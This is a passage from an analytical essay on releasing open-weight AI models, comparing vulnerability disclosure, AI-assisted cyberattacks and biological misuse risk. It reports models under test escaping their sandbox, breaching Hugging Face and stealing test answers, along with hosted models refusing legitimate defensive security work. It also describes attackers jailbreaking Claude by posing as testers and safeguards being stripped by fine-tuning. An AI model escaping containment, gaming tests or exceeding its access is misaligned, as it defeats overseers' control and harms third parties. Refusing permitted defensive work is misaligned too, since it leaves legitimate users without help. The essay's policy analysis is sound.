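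The Cyentia study also does not test the best argument for full disclosure, which is that embarrassment could well speed up a software maker, even if it has no effect on an overworked hospital administrator. Cyentia measured how fast organisations installed patches, whereas Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang measured how fast makers wrote them. Together, the two studies favour coordinated disclosure with a firm deadline, because it puts pressure on the maker without giving attackers a working exploit before users have a patch.

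### What would count as a patch for a model

The case for disclosing software flaws depends on their eventually being patched. Shevlane and Dafoe made the availability of a fix central to their account of who gains from published knowledge, and the studies support this. Anyone who wants to apply disclosure norms to model weights therefore has to say what the patch would be, which could be a repair to the model or to whatever the model attacks.

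A developer can repair a hosted model for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable's new filter, but it can't repair copies that people have downloaded. If a researcher discovers that a downloaded model's safeguards fail, giving the developer ninety days' notice before publishing would not get those copies repaired.

Fixing the targets is more promising, at least when they are software. Releasing a model that is good at hacking can be compared to publishing a very large number of vulnerabilities at once, except that attackers still have to run the model to find them. If defenders run an equally good model first and fix what it finds, the release helps attackers much less.

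This works only if a given model can find a limited number of flaws. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that finding flaws made software much better, because he saw little sign that the number remaining was falling. If a program contains thousands of serious flaws and each searcher finds a different dozen, fixing the dozen found by one searcher barely reduces what the next can find.

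Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different models increasingly find the same flaws. This makes secrecy more dangerous, since an attacker's model may find a flaw while the software's maker is still working on the patch. More encouragingly, it also makes each patch more valuable, because the attacker's model would probably have found the flaw that defenders fixed.

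Some software is hard or impossible to patch. The maker of an old router may have gone out of business, and a hospital may be unable to update a scanner without having it recertified. A model can also help someone attack people directly, including their bodies, and no software company can patch those weaknesses.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied something like coordinated disclosure to a whole model. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave selected organisations that maintain important software access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting the model on general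 sale.

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic also used the model to search open source projects and reported the flaws it found to their maintainers. By October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access for vetted defenders, according to *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026).

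Anthropic's restricted release resembles coordinated disclosure because the people who could fix the flaws got a head start on those who might exploit them. But Project Zero sets its own deadline and can grant an exception, whereas the head start Anthropic gave ends when somebody else releases a model of similar ability without the same restrictions, on a date neither Anthropic nor its partners choose. A vulnerability report also has an obvious recipient, the maker of the flawed program. A model that can attack nearly all software has thousands of possible recipients, and Anthropic had to pick a few dozen. Small projects depended on what Anthropic had time to send them.

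Anthropic never published the weights either, so it carried out only the first half of a coordinated disclosure. A developer that does publish weights could carry out both halves by hosting the model for maintainers for some months, so that they could find and fix what vulnerabilities they could, and then releasing it. The developer would lose sales and attention because of the delay, and the delay would protect nobody if an equally capable open model were already available.

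Progress with repairs has been slow. A copy of the dashboard's text that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* says that by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open source projects, and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12 per cent. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later:

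(1,596 − 629) ÷ 1,596 ≈ 61 per cent

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical, counting 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. The company found that 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws credited Anthropic, about half a per cent of the year's total, and it found evidence that attackers had used two of those flaws. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and its count of fixes is too low. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the 217 included only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic's figure of 629 included every patch that maintainers had published. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products, which may be most of the benefit.

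The low number of exploited flaws is also weak evidence about danger. In Cyentia's data, attackers exploited only 3.7 per cent of all flaws, and the flaws in VulnCheck's count have been public for a few months at most. If the programme worked perfectly, almost nobody would exploit the flaws it found.

VulnCheck's argument about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a model can produce reports much faster than they can check them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that moves data over networks and runs on billions of devices. In May he spent hours on five "confirmed" Mythos findings and was left with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl published, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. Outside reviewers looked at only 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings and judged 94.2 per cent of those valid. According to Cornelißen,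 their definition of "valid" also includes duplicates and problems that maintainers decline to fix.

### How far a head start goes

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose that open-weight models trail the best closed models by 180 days, close to the measured gap in hacking. On day 0 a closed model finds a flaw and the maker publishes a patch. On day 180 an open model can find the same flaw. If organisations fix half of the machines that remain exposed in every half-life, then:

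share still exposed = (½)^(days ÷ half-life)

In Cyentia's figures, the half-life of software flaws, meaning the time organisations took to fix half of them, was 15 days for Google products and 28 days for Microsoft products. For Linux and SAP, a maker of business software, it was about 900 days.

22-day half-life: (½)^(180 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3 per cent

900-day half-life: (½)^(180 ÷ 900) ≈ 0.87, or 87 per cent

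The same head start would leave about 3,400 of a million machines open to attack by the open model's users with the first kind of software, and about 870,000 with the second.

The formula is too favorable to defenders, however, because in practice repair starts fast and then slows down. The right-hand column of the next table shows what Cyentia and SC Magazine reported. The middle row uses the flaws whose patches were released before any exploit code.

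| Half-life | Exposed after 90 days, by the formula | Exposed after 180 days, by the formula | Exposed after about 180 days, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 6% | 0.3% | 25% for Microsoft products |
| 97 days | 53% | 28% | 41% |
| 900 days | 93% | 87% | More than 75% for Linux and SAP |

For Microsoft products, organisations took 28 days to fix the first half of the flaws and another 152 days to fix the next quarter. In the middle row, the formula fits well at three months, when 51 per cent of machines were still exposed, but it predicts 7 per cent after a year, when the true share was 29 per cent. Organisations quickly update the machines they know about and can restart. The rest may be forgotten, or may control equipment that people are afraid to switch off. Attackers take advantage of the machines left unpatched. In the Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation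 in the Wild*, 38 per cent of exploitation attempts targeted flaws more than ten years old.

The example also assumes that a patch is available on day 0, which is optimistic because many of Anthropic's early reports had no known patch after five months. If finding, checking and patching a vulnerability take 90 of the 180 days, users have 90 days left to install the patch. Even if the share of unpatched machines halves every 22 days, 6 per cent would still be exposed when the open model arrives.

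Programmers also ship new code with new flaws every day, and an open model released on day 180 can search a program that came out on day 179. But defenders can search new code with the strongest closed model before releasing it, an option they lack for old software. If most companies did so, a lasting six-month gap between closed and open models would protect new software fairly well, though the many older machines would stay exposed for years.

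When the half-life is long, a longer head start helps much less than faster repair. At a half-life of 900 days, doubling the head start to a year reduces the exposed share only from 87 per cent to about 75. Keeping the original head start but cutting the half-life to 97 days would reduce it to 28 per cent. Governments and companies that worry about open models therefore have good reason to spend money on automatic updates and replacing old equipment, whatever they decide about releasing weights.

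### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their disclosure deadlines in November 2026, three days apart, and gave AI as the reason. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers with similar tools may find them too. Anthropic thinks that a 90-day wait made sense only while a flaw was likely to stay private for months.

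| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others |
| Extra wait after a patch | None (previously 30 days) | 30 days (previously 45) |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch. Cyentia praised Project Zero's extra 30 days in 2021 and thought an even longer wait would help. Silvanovich now considers the wait pointless because a model can work out the flaw from a patch almost at once, so withholding details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Under its new rule, Project Zero publishes on the deadline even if the maker released a patch the day before or has not released one. Anthropic still waits after a patch, though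 for less time. Its older policy text lets it extend the wait when a patch is unusually hard to install.

Project Zero's reasoning fits what Arora and colleagues saw in 2003, when patches already seemed to help attackers, but it may go too far. A skilled group with a good model can turn a patch into an exploit in hours. Less capable attackers may still wait for someone to publish the details, and the 15-fold difference in Cyentia's data suggests that there are many of them, even if popularity explains part of it. Fewer attackers will wait as open models improve, since a model can compare the patched and unpatched code for anyone who asks.

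The two organisations also treat severity differently. Anthropic gives makers less time for the most dangerous flaws, which pushes them to fix those first. Silvanovich objects that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not whether attackers will find it. That is true, but it is still sensible for a maker with more reports than it can handle to start with the flaws that could do the most harm.

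Companies that receive many of Project Zero's reports warned that moving too fast could hurt users by publishing flaws before makers had time to fix them. They said a very short deadline could also make companies fix Project Zero's findings before worse flaws reported by others, or give up on the deadline altogether. Project Zero spread the change over 14 months because of these objections. Anthropic makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws in shared technical standards, where no single company can issue the patch.

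Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its own deadline. When it announced the change, it had unpublished reports of serious flaws that were more than 90 days old, and it gave the maintainers of the affected programs another 30 days. The extension is humane towards volunteers, but it weakens the threat of publication that makes deadlines work, and users remained exposed to flaws that another model might find.

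Since 26 October, curl has returned to full disclosure for low- and medium-severity flaws. It accepts reports of these flaws only in public, because its maintainers could no longer handle the "avalanche" of reports in private.

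## The record of open-weight models in cyberattack and defence

In autumn 2026, when curl's maintainers were overwhelmed with reports of flaws, governments began to warn that attackers were using AI to break into organisations. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", such as Villager and HexStrike. These connect a language model to hacking tools and let the model choose what to try next. Developers originally made them for red teams. The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a program send requests to a hosted model,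 and the resellers sell this access without the provider's permission.

The framework that attracted the most attention was ARTEX, which reportedly played a part in an October attack on the European Commission. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), it was released in July as an open source tool for testers, attackers were misusing it by August, and it disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, of which 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after 8 October. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the tool's removal from GitHub evidently did not stop it from spreading.

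The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world. Attackers used ARTEX and similar frameworks for several stages of an intrusion, from searching for a way in to extracting data. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), an executive order requires the agency to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the warning's title is not a claim about how capable the models were.

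### Which models the attackers used

Neither warning distinguishes attacks that used open models from attacks that used hosted ones. The FBI lists traces that ARTEX can leave on a victim's network, but these traces identify only the framework, not the model it used. Some other reports are more specific.

| Attack | Model | Who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug malware in Ukraine, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, through a hosting service | Ukrainian investigators |
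| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Claude, hosted | Anthropic |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Claude, hosted | Anthropic |
| Break-ins to more than 600 firewalls, early 2026 | Several commercial AI services, unnamed | Amazon |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI models with reduced safeguards | OpenAI |
| ARTEX campaigns, autumn 2026 | Unknown | – |
| Attacks behind the NCSC's warning, autumn 2026 | Open models or resold access, with no breakdown | – |

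LameHug is a clear case of attackers using an open model. The malware sent the model task descriptions in ordinary language and ran the commands it returned. It reached the model through a hosting service, which could have cut it off. Ukrainian officials linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. The hackers used Claude and told it they were security testers.

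Misuse of hosted models is easier to detect, so the table does not show that attackers prefer them. Anthropic knew about its two cases because it could see the accounts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that developers of open models cannot monitor users this way, although it was written for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) adds that people running a model privately can disable any watermark and keep their activity unrecorded.

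Victims often cannot tell whether an attack used a hosted or an open model. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of an intruder's actions and still did not know which kind had produced them. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

Nobody can therefore say what share of the autumn's attacks depended on open models, so the marginal risk of these models is unmeasured. The NCSC's mention of resellers suggests that attackers treat illicit access to hosted models as an alternative. If so, some would have attacked without open models. But resold accounts are probably a worse option, because providers can find and close them.

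### More attacks without new methods

The NCSC wrote that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because the frameworks work fast, search exhaustively, adjust immediately when something fails, and cost little to run.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 per cent of organisations have left a working password somewhere public. A gang with time to examine 40 organisations a month will find two such passwords. If software lets the gang examine 1,000, the gang will find 50. The number of victims could rise 25-fold even though no organisation has become weaker and no attacker has learned anything new.

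Amazon's account of the firewall break-ins fits this pattern. The attacker got in through login pages that owners had exposed to the internet and protected with weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls' software. The FBI similarly warns that AI-assisted attackers quickly combine several small configuration mistakes to take control of a system.

New flaws seem to have mattered less. British officials noted on 3 November that the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities had not yet brought a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This supports Saxe's view that a shortage of flaws had not been holding attackers back. They may have been held back by a shortage of labour, which a cheap model supplies.

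The frameworks also send bursts of requests that defenders can easily detect. The NCSC warns that future versions may be harder to detect.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI accidentally caused the best-documented AI intrusion of 2026. It had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, could exploit software (OpenAI, 2026). To find the limit of their abilities, the company had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters that its public products use.

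The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched program packages for them and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took solutions from its production database. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggests that the models were trying to do well on the test.

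Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset made one of the company's data-processing machines run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The language models that Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts helped reveal the intrusion.

Staff also tried to analyse the log with AI, starting with leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM 5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what they estimated would usually take days. No credentials or attacker data had to leave the company.

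This case shows that a defender with an urgent, legitimate need can find the hosted models unusable and an open one good enough, but not how often that happens. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because its business depends on open models and it has the hardware and staff to set up a very large one during an emergency.

Hugging Face might also have avoided the refusals without an open model if it had already belonged to an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. OpenAI has since admitted it. But using OpenAI's models for the analysis would still have meant sending data outside Hugging Face. Evidence about a then-unidentified intruder would have gone to OpenAI, whose own models had carried out the intrusion.

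Hugging Face advises other defenders to set up a capable model on their own machines before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Willison goes further and calls the incident the best case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

Critics of open release can also cite the same incident. OpenAI later reported that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. If the company's own judgement is right, the intrusion shows what such models can do without those safeguards. Anyone who downloads an equally strong model can run it without them permanently.

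### Defenders' use of open models

More systematic evidence comes mainly from tests. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, the open models completed more of the safe tasks than any closed model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused most of these tasks but completed 78 per cent of those it accepted.

On a smaller set of tasks, Opus 5.5 accepted 53 per cent of the safe requests when the researchers gave no context, and 37 to 51 per cent when they added a plausible reason, such as working on a security team or testing a client's network. Defenders who explain their purpose may therefore get less help than those who say nothing.

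The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, also provides evidence about repairing flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that the winning team fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities, which is easy to do with access to the weights. But the finalists also relied heavily on hosted models, so their results do not show how much the open models contributed.

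Real repairs have increased too. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Those totals do not separate flaws that people found with open models from the rest, so the defensive benefit of open models is as hard to count as their misuse. Anthropic's large search for flaws used a closed model.

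### Ability and safeguards in tests

Tests leave little doubt that open models have become much better at hacking. In early 2025, the main evidence about the hacking ability of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was a score, cited by De Gregorio, of above 90 per cent on a multiple-choice test of offensive knowledge. By 2026, testers were measuring how much of an attack open models could carry out on their own.

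The results of open-weight models vary with the difficulty of the task. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploit development, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, while the strongest closed models succeeded in 20 on average. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. The gap between open and closed models was much smaller in a November test by the evaluation company Vals. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model came only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking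 model that OpenAI restricts to selected users.

Price may matter as much as ability to an attacker who wants to try many targets. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

Trained refusals offer little protection against any of this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also assisted without resistance. A criminal who wants help with hacking therefore often has no safeguard to remove. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to manipulate with clever prompts than other Chinese open models, but that people who run their own copy can still get around its safeguards.

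Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. Thinking Machines, which publishes weights, says that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard for an open model. Two developers of open models therefore agree with the government testers on this, which is telling because both developers would benefit from being able to say the opposite.

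### The precedent that came closest

Of the precedents, the attack tools that security testers published were the best guide to this record. Criminals had taken up Metasploit and Mimikatz and used them against old weaknesses in badly maintained networks. The same happened with ARTEX within weeks. The precedent applies almost directly, because ARTEX is itself a security tester's tool with a model attached.

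That precedent also suggests where enforcement might work. The count of ARTEX control panels shows that investigators can find this framework much as they found Cobalt Strike's servers, although they cannot find the model behind it in the same way.

Vulnerability disclosure was a good guide to who would suffer, namely organisations that are slow to apply known fixes. Encryption was a poor guide to how soon criminals would adopt the models, because most of them ignored PGP while it was inconvenient, and a framework that takes instructions in plain language removes much of that inconvenience. Compilers were the worst precedent, because they left all the work of an intrusion to the attacker.

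According to the NCSC, ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is the best evidence for improving defences rather than restricting models, and it comes from an agency with no stake in open weights. But most of that practice has been standard advice for years, and attacks still rose among organisations that had not followed it. Many organisations will probably still have the autumn's weaknesses next year.

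AI may not help those organisations soon. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects it to benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses almost nothing when an attack fails, whereas a defensive AI that wrongly disconnects a hospital's equipment could hurt patients. The FBI nonetheless recommends automating the first response to an attack, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines. It also recommends running automated tests to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

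### Thinking Machines' conditions for release

Thinking Machines, an American company that has released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, favours openness but thinks indiscriminate release is unsafe. It proposes that developers assess both the model and the world it is released into. They should ask what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens after someone removes its safeguards. They should also ask whether organisations can patch in time or catch an attack in progress.

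The company would widen access in stages, using whichever is the most open option that the evidence supports:

- Selected defenders use the hosted model first, to find and fix weaknesses.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the provider's computers, and vetted researchers study its internals.
- The public uses it under monitoring, which shows how people try to misuse it.
- The developer publishes the weights, if the earlier stages support doing so.

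This works like coordinated disclosure, except that it ends with a decision about whether to release the model instead of a fixed deadline. A model that is too dangerous to release today might become safe enough once defenders have fixed more of the flaws it can exploit.

Thinking Machines and four outside organisations tested its Inkling model. The company also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, found them no more dangerous than open models already in circulation, and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. This is a sound test of marginal risk for one developer, and it covers the kind of version a criminal would use. But because it compares Inkling with existing open models, it misses the combined effect of many releases that each add a little risk. Thinking Machines partly anticipates this problem by calling the finding important but not sufficient,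 and it expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier.

The proposal does not yet specify what evidence should move a model to the next stage, how to measure whether defenders are ready, or what should stop a release. Thinking Machines also sells hosted fine-tuning, which is one of the stages it recommends. As with any head start, a competitor's release could cut the stages short.

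Others have proposed similar compromises. Tse and colleagues would set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open models than for hosted ones, because a developer cannot add controls to an open model after release. De Gregorio would regulate particular capabilities, such as consistently writing exploits for critical flaws, and leave the rest of the model open. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also want tiered release. They wrote in July 2025 that open models had not yet caused widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

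### The case against restriction

Opponents of restrictions can now cite the record as well as precedent. A rule about future releases would not take GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 away from the autumn's attackers, who could also buy illicit access to hosted models. Better passwords and fewer exposed systems would have stopped nearly all of the attacks, whichever model was used. The most sophisticated intrusion on the list came from the laboratory of a developer of closed models.

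Restrictions would also limit defenders. Hugging Face could turn to an open model when the hosted ones refused, and a smaller organisation is less likely to get into a trusted access programme. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the incident by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The July letter had already argued that defenders should have models as strong as the attackers'.

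This case for release is persuasive for models no stronger than the ones people can already download, since withholding another would inconvenience defenders and do little to hinder attackers. It is weaker for a model that would be a large advance on existing open models, because no substitute is freely available and the evidence that good security practice protects defenders comes from attacks that exploited familiar weaknesses.

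Closed models have already made such advances. AISI cautioned in July that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk. If open models stay four to seven months behind, people may be able to download a comparable model by the summer of 2027. Such a model could find flaws that have no patch yet, even in organisations that had followed all of the NCSC's advice.

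## Biological misuse, where no software update helps

All the software precedents come from a field where programmers can usually repair even a serious flaw, then copy the patch to a million machines at almost no cost. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, defenders would have to make physical goods and deliver them to people.

### How long biological defences take

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Testing took until December. Half of the world's people had received a full course of a COVID-19 vaccine by about the end of 2021, roughly 700 days after the design, even though governments had paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Millions of people had died by then. Some software takes even longer to patch, but a company can restore a computer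 from a backup.

Stockpiled masks and better ventilation protect against many airborne infections, including ones nobody has identified yet, so they are the closest equivalent to a software patch issued in advance. But governments have to replace masks that expire, and owners have to refit buildings one at a time. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to strengthen defences deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. AI could speed up vaccine design, but design was already quick compared with the other steps in developing Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

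Open models trail closed ones by months, and this delay helps defenders less against biological misuse than against software attacks. Half a year is long enough to patch well-maintained software, but not to test a new vaccine and give it to a whole country.

### Estimates of the damage

This difference in speed is Dario Amodei's main reason for doubting that broad access helps defenders. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he worried that capable models could help attackers quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He said defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. The safety tests he proposed would have to be worldwide, and he thought China might agree to them because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in its interest too.

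A LessWrong essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, puts a number on the danger. It concerns open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author expects their release to kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million. It puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year:

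deaths at exactly 0.1 per cent: 30 million × 0.001 = 30,000

chance needed for 100,000 deaths: 100,000 ÷ 30 million ≈ 0.33 per cent

The headline figure therefore holds only if the added chance of a pandemic is about a third of one per cent, or if some pandemics are much deadlier than COVID-19. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that releasing the weights adds that much economic benefit over offering the same model only as a hosted service.

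The estimate depends heavily on how many people want to cause a pandemic and are competent enough to try. A well-publicised first attack could also inspire others, as mass shootings have. The baseline for comparison is a world in which no open model has this ability and hosted models have good safeguards. If attackers can already use another model with this ability, one more release adds less risk.

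Two other studies show how much the assumptions matter. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports 46 experts' forecasts of how the risk of a human-caused epidemic would change if models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

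| Estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected extra deaths a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong essay | Up by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Study of lone attackers | From 0.15% to 1.0% | 12,000 | About $100 billion |
| Median of the 46 experts | From 0.3% to 1.5% | At least 1,200 | – |

The last death figure is the rise of 1.2 percentage points multiplied by 100,000 deaths, the toll of the smallest epidemic the experts were asked to consider. For an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19, the figure would be 360,000. One of the first two estimates assumes eight times as many deaths as the other, and they overlap at $100 billion only because they use different values for a life. Neither the second nor the third estimate isolates the effect of publishing weights.

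Despite the estimate, the essay's author would not campaign for or against such releases. Open weights let outside researchers study how to keep AI under human control, and the author thinks AI has about a 30 per cent chance of taking over. The essay puts expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of the expected epidemic deaths. On the same figures, someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely should oppose release. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and worked mostly with smaller, less dangerous ones.

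### Failed attackers and early warnings

Scott Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten essay that he is less worried about bioterrorism because most bioterrorists are bad at it. The median non-state incident in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks killed no one. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed.

But if these attackers failed because they lacked expertise, their record is a poor guide to what attackers with expert help could do. Alexander's second argument does not depend on their incompetence. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and governments to clamp down as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills even two people. He concedes that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so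 fast. But he thinks AI would probably also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough to make them clamp down.

A ban after a small attack would stop later releases but leave every existing copy in use. That would be tolerable if each open model were only slightly more capable than the last, but much less so if the model used in the first attack could already help with a far worse one.

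### Novices in a real laboratory

Making a pathogen also requires manual skill, which a model cannot directly supply. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus, without using a dangerous one. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading closed models with their safety filters off.

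Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. But people with models got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

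These results are much weaker than written tests would suggest. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on problems at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also cites evidence that frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Accurate guidance was evidently not enough for most of the novices in the laboratory to succeed.

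The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of the risk moved closer together after they learned the laboratory results and saw one another's estimates. They thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from models, which suggests they see laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles.

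The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable one with the models of late 2026. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) included biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts after five cases of research that could have aided weapons development. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings, described them as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If the same people had used a downloaded model, no developer could have seen what they were doing or cut them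 off.

### Testing a model as an attacker would modify it

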